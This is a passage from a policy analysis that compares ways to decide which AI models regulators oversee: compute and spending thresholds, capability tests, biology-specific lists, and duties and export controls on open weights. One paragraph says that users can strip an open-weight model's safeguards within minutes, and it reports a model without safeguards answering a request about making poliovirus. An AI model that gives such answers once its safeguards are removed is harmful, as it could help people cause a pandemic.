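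MIRI wants to halt development until people can build superintelligence safely, so it didn't design its thresholds for ordinary oversight. Other treaty proposals set widely different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them give numbers, with outright bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Some of these proposals also set hardware thresholds. MIRI's would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, while two others start at the equivalent of roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

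Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *Taking control* (2023) also recommended a ban above 10^24 FLOP, partly because the vast majority of AI development needed far less. Three years later, even DeepSeek's cheaper V4-Flash model used about 2.5 times that much. The compute needed for any given capability also keeps falling. If it falls tenfold a year, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP gives regulators two more years before a capability can be trained below it, and lowering it to 10^22 gives them four. MIRI's plan would also restrict research into better training methods, which should slow that fall. A government that adopted the thresholds without the research limits would only delay when dangerous capabilities can be trained below them.

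A developer might also stay under a low threshold and compensate by having the model generate more reasoning tokens before it answers. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this against public test results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a post written during a fellowship at MIRI. Extra reasoning brought smaller and smaller gains until it stopped helping, and models with more training compute did better at any given amount of reasoning. To reach 70 percent on a hard science exam, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 10^25 needed about 111,000. The first figure is about 14 times the second, although the post gives the ratio as about 25.

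Longer thinking can partly replace training compute, but only up to a point. The data behind this are sparse, and many of the compute figures for closed models are estimates. Ord also worries that a model that thinks for a long time can write high-quality training data for its successor, which is harder to dismiss. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index has been falling about 73-fold a year. That figure is very uncertain, but if it's even roughly right, developers can afford to produce a lot of such data.

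### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models different rules would cover.

| Rule | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
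| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models per year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The first two rows are cumulative, while the third counts one year's releases, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference in workload. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP when Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025. Reaching 165 would mean adding roughly 36 a year on average, with more in the later years. The relative rule would still cover less than half as many new models a year, and that number wouldn't grow.

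The workload stays stable because of how developers divide up their compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that in 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of all training compute. Suppose that the largest run takes 20 percent of the year's total, and that the average model in this top group uses 30 percent as much as the largest (both numbers are invented). The group then contains

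0.9 / (0.2 × 0.3) = 15 models

Total compute doesn't appear in the calculation, so the industry can grow without adding models to the group. The count depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run used half of all training compute, the same calculation would give only six models.

The forecast relies on trends from 2017 to 2023 and on a database of notable models, which probably leaves out many smaller models. It also includes models that the EU wouldn't regulate, such as those offered only in China, but leaves out modified versions of existing models, which might count as separate models.

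Like the relative threshold that Hooker proposed, this one rises as frontier models use more compute, so it doesn't stay at a fixed level of danger. Kumar and Manning cite the compute used for frontier models growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall out of the top group after about a year and a half, even if training methods didn't improve.

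Better methods shorten this further. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in the largest run so far, that the largest run grows by a factor of k each year, and that the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of g each year. A developer can reproduce the capability below the relative threshold after

t = ln(10) / ln(g × k)

For a fixed threshold that starts in the same place, k is 1.

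| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold (k = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps an agency's workload manageable by dropping models that may be as dangerous as the ones it used to inspect. The rule is reasonable for choosing which models get the most expensive tests, but it shouldn't exempt the others from all oversight. To apply it, a regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which frontier companies usually keep secret.

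### Capability tests

MIRI's treaty proposal acknowledges that a limit based on what a model can do would be better than one based on compute, but it uses compute because compute is easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues also call capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute. Capability limits are attractive for overseeing cheap models because a test with a fixed pass mark doesn't depend on how the developer built the model. A model that can break into a defended network fails the test whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

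This works only if the pass mark stays fixed. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A rule based on rank has the same problem as a relative compute threshold. It may suit a government that wants to protect its best technology, but not one worried about models people can already download.

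A capability rule also has to specify how hard testers should try. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models shows that each usually scored higher when it reasoned for longer. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by reporting results with a small reasoning budget. A sensible rule would set the budget at what a serious attacker could afford, and testers would have to repeat the test as computing gets cheaper.

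A capability rule also needs a way to choose which models to test. Koessler and colleagues would use compute, so dangerous models below the compute threshold could still go untested.

### The developer's size or spending

California and New York already use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but only among those that have crossed the compute threshold. Revenue or spending could instead be the main trigger, as in Epoch AI's suggestion of regulating whole organisations. A large company's duties would then cover every model it trains, including small models, specialised models and those it uses only internally.

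Research spending is a better measure than revenue, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. A threshold of $100 million a year in research compute would have covered OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, based on the spending figures given earlier. But the two Chinese companies' figures are public mainly because both were listing on a stock exchange, and a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento couldn't easily check the accounts of a private company in China.

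A spending threshold also goes out of date faster than a FLOP threshold, because chips get cheaper while methods improve. And it misses people who build on someone else's model. A group of five people who retrain a downloaded model might spend a few thousand dollars, and any spending threshold low enough to include them would also cover ordinary businesses.

### Lower limits for particular fields

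The revoked American threshold of 10^23 operations is the obvious precedent for biology, but a limit would have to be much lower to cover many specialised tools. A single A100 chip at peak speed could perform all of AlphaFold's training operations in less than four days. A limit that low would apply to ordinary university research, and regulators would have no practical way to find everyone who crossed it.

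A list of dangerous functions would probably work better than a numerical threshold. The RAND review described earlier put only 13 tools in its highest category. A government could require safeguards for any tool that predicts which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, however little compute it used. The inequality supports this approach, because H is very large for a pandemic and c is small when the list is short.

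China's October proposal has a list of this kind. Besides AI, it would add five biomedical technologies to the country's export control catalogue, in areas that include disease-causing microbes, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Somebody has to keep any list up to date, and it can't include a tool whose dangerous use nobody has thought of.

### Duties before publishing weights

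A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. With the invented values used earlier, oversight of a dangerous model is worth $2 million before publication and $100,000 afterwards. This is a strong reason to attach duties to publishing weights, whatever the model cost to train.

Several proposals would make the way a model is released depend on how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, along with investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society. An article in Just Security also recommends basing each model's release on its risk. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A rule that applied only to dangerous models would fit his stated view, though his company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain from rules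 that made open ones harder to release.

Testers can measure what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards by removing them first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing such models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. The objection is a good one when the test only measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* gives an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though that doesn't show the answer would have worked.

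The harder problem is the number of models. The leaderboard that Puri used listed more than 5,000 open models, and testing each at $500,000 would cost more than $2.5 billion. Most are probably harmless. If p is 1 in 10,000 for an ordinary open-weight model, and r and H are the same as before, oversight is worth $20,000 per model, far less than the cost of a full test.

A cheap first screen changes the result. Suppose that an automatic test costs $5,000 and flags one model in 50 for full testing, and that the flagged models carry 80 percent of the danger. The average cost per model is

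$5,000 + $500,000 / 50 = $15,000

and the average benefit is 80 percent of $20,000, or $16,000. Screening just about pays, although a full test of every model would be a huge waste. The margin is thin and the numbers are invented, but they show what a regulator would need to find out, mainly how much of the danger a cheap test can pick up.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and let other countries take the lead in open models. A cost of $500,000 matters much more to a small developer than to Amazon. A government could reduce the burden by paying for the screen and setting a short deadline for the result. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the United States make developing safer open-weight models a national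 priority. That would give businesses a better choice, but someone who wants to cause harm would still download the less safe model.

### Controls on exporting and hosting models

Export controls are another way to stop a model from spreading. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

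The government later reversed the decision. An article in Lawfare argues that the episode damaged trust in American companies and that rebuilding it will be hard. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If customers respond by moving to open-weight models, which nobody can turn off, an export control on a closed model may leave governments with less oversight than before.

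An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, treated published weights differently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how it controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but exempted models with public weights. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep a capability from spreading, because there is little point in guarding something people can already download. But every strong open-weight release would have removed some closed models from control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before it could have much effect.

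Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. One candidate is the cloud company that rents out chips for training. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) told these companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train a controlled model for an organisation based in certain countries. This check happens before the model is released, so r could be fairly high, but it doesn't cover a developer that owns its chips or rents them from a company outside American control.

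Oversight could also apply to companies that run finished models for customers. According to a second article in Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations that the government considers a security risk. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

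Hosting controls would affect large models most, because a model that fits on a laptop needs no host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026), far too many for a home computer, so most law-abiding American users would lose access if domestic hosts dropped it. A criminal could still rent servers abroad, where American investigators would find it harder to see what he was doing.

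China's government is in a much better position to stop Chinese developers from publishing dangerous weights, and during 2026 it began to consider restrictions. In July, according to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as a ban on public release. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government was moving towards a system with three tiers. Developers could freely publish models with basic capabilities, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

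The draft that followed on 16 October covers 23 AI technologies. It would restrict the overseas deployment of models containing them but not access through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse. The American order of June did nearly the reverse by restricting foreigners' access to models that Anthropic was already hosting.

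The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it doesn't cover existing open-weight models. Its treatment of new ones is less clear. While the catalogue is under revision, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. Publishing weights under an open licence could arguably count as licensing for use abroad. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the registration rule took effect.

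*A Closing Door on Open Weights*, an October analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of these models now but is making clear that it can. Moonshot's November release fits this second view better. Under either view, the controls would follow Beijing's priorities, so they might keep a commercially valuable model in China but allow the release of a cheaper one that is capable enough to cause harm.

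### Four models under each option

Four example models, all invented except Kimi K3, make the options easier to compare. The first is a closed American frontier model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is assumed to be the largest run so far. The second is Kimi K3, a large foreign open-weight model that probably took between 0.9 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The third is a small model that an American start-up distilled from a stronger one and plans to publish. It took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as gpt-oss-20b. The fourth is a protein design tool that a university trained with 10^21 FLOP and also plans to publish.

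| Option | Closed frontier model | Kimi K3 | Small distilled model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limits | Bans it | Bans it, if China joins | Monitors it | Misses it |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fixed capability test | Catches it | Catches it, after release | Catches it, if someone tests it | Needs a special test |
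| $100 million in research spending | Catches it | May catch it, but hard to check | Misses it | Misses it |
| List of dangerous biological functions | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if listed |
| Duties before publishing weights | Misses it | Only China can enforce them | Catches it | Catches it |
| Export controls at home | Can catch it | Only China can, before release | Can catch it before release | Can catch it, if listed |

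Most options cover closed frontier models, so a government concerned only with those models can choose the trigger that is easiest to administer. That is probably still a compute threshold, since developers know how much compute they plan to use before training starts.

Changing the threshold makes little difference for Kimi K3, because the EU's existing threshold probably covers it and the difficulty is making Moonshot comply. A Western government can still test the model after release and warn people about its capabilities. In the inequality, r is then the share of expected harm that the warning prevents, rather than a measure of how well the regulator controls the developer. With the earlier values, a $500,000 test pays for itself if r is more than 5 percent. That seems achievable for hacking, where defenders can act on a warning within days, but it would be harder in biology.

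The small distilled model is the strongest case for imposing duties at publication, because a government can still enforce them against a domestic start-up. MIRI's limits would cover it too, but they would also apply to every other training run above 10^22 FLOP. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have regulated distillation itself. The industry letter's signatories object that every major laboratory uses the technique, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. They have an obvious interest in keeping distillation legal, but they are right that a rule against it would catch a great deal of ordinary work. Screening models before publication avoids this problem, because testers need to know only what the small model can do, not which models it learned from.

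The university's protein tool needs a rule written for biology. A general duty before publication would apply to it, but the automatic screen would have to include tasks that such tools perform, because a test designed for chatbots would not run on them. A biologist would probably need to examine the tool, which costs more per model but is practical when only a few dozen tools are advanced enough to matter.
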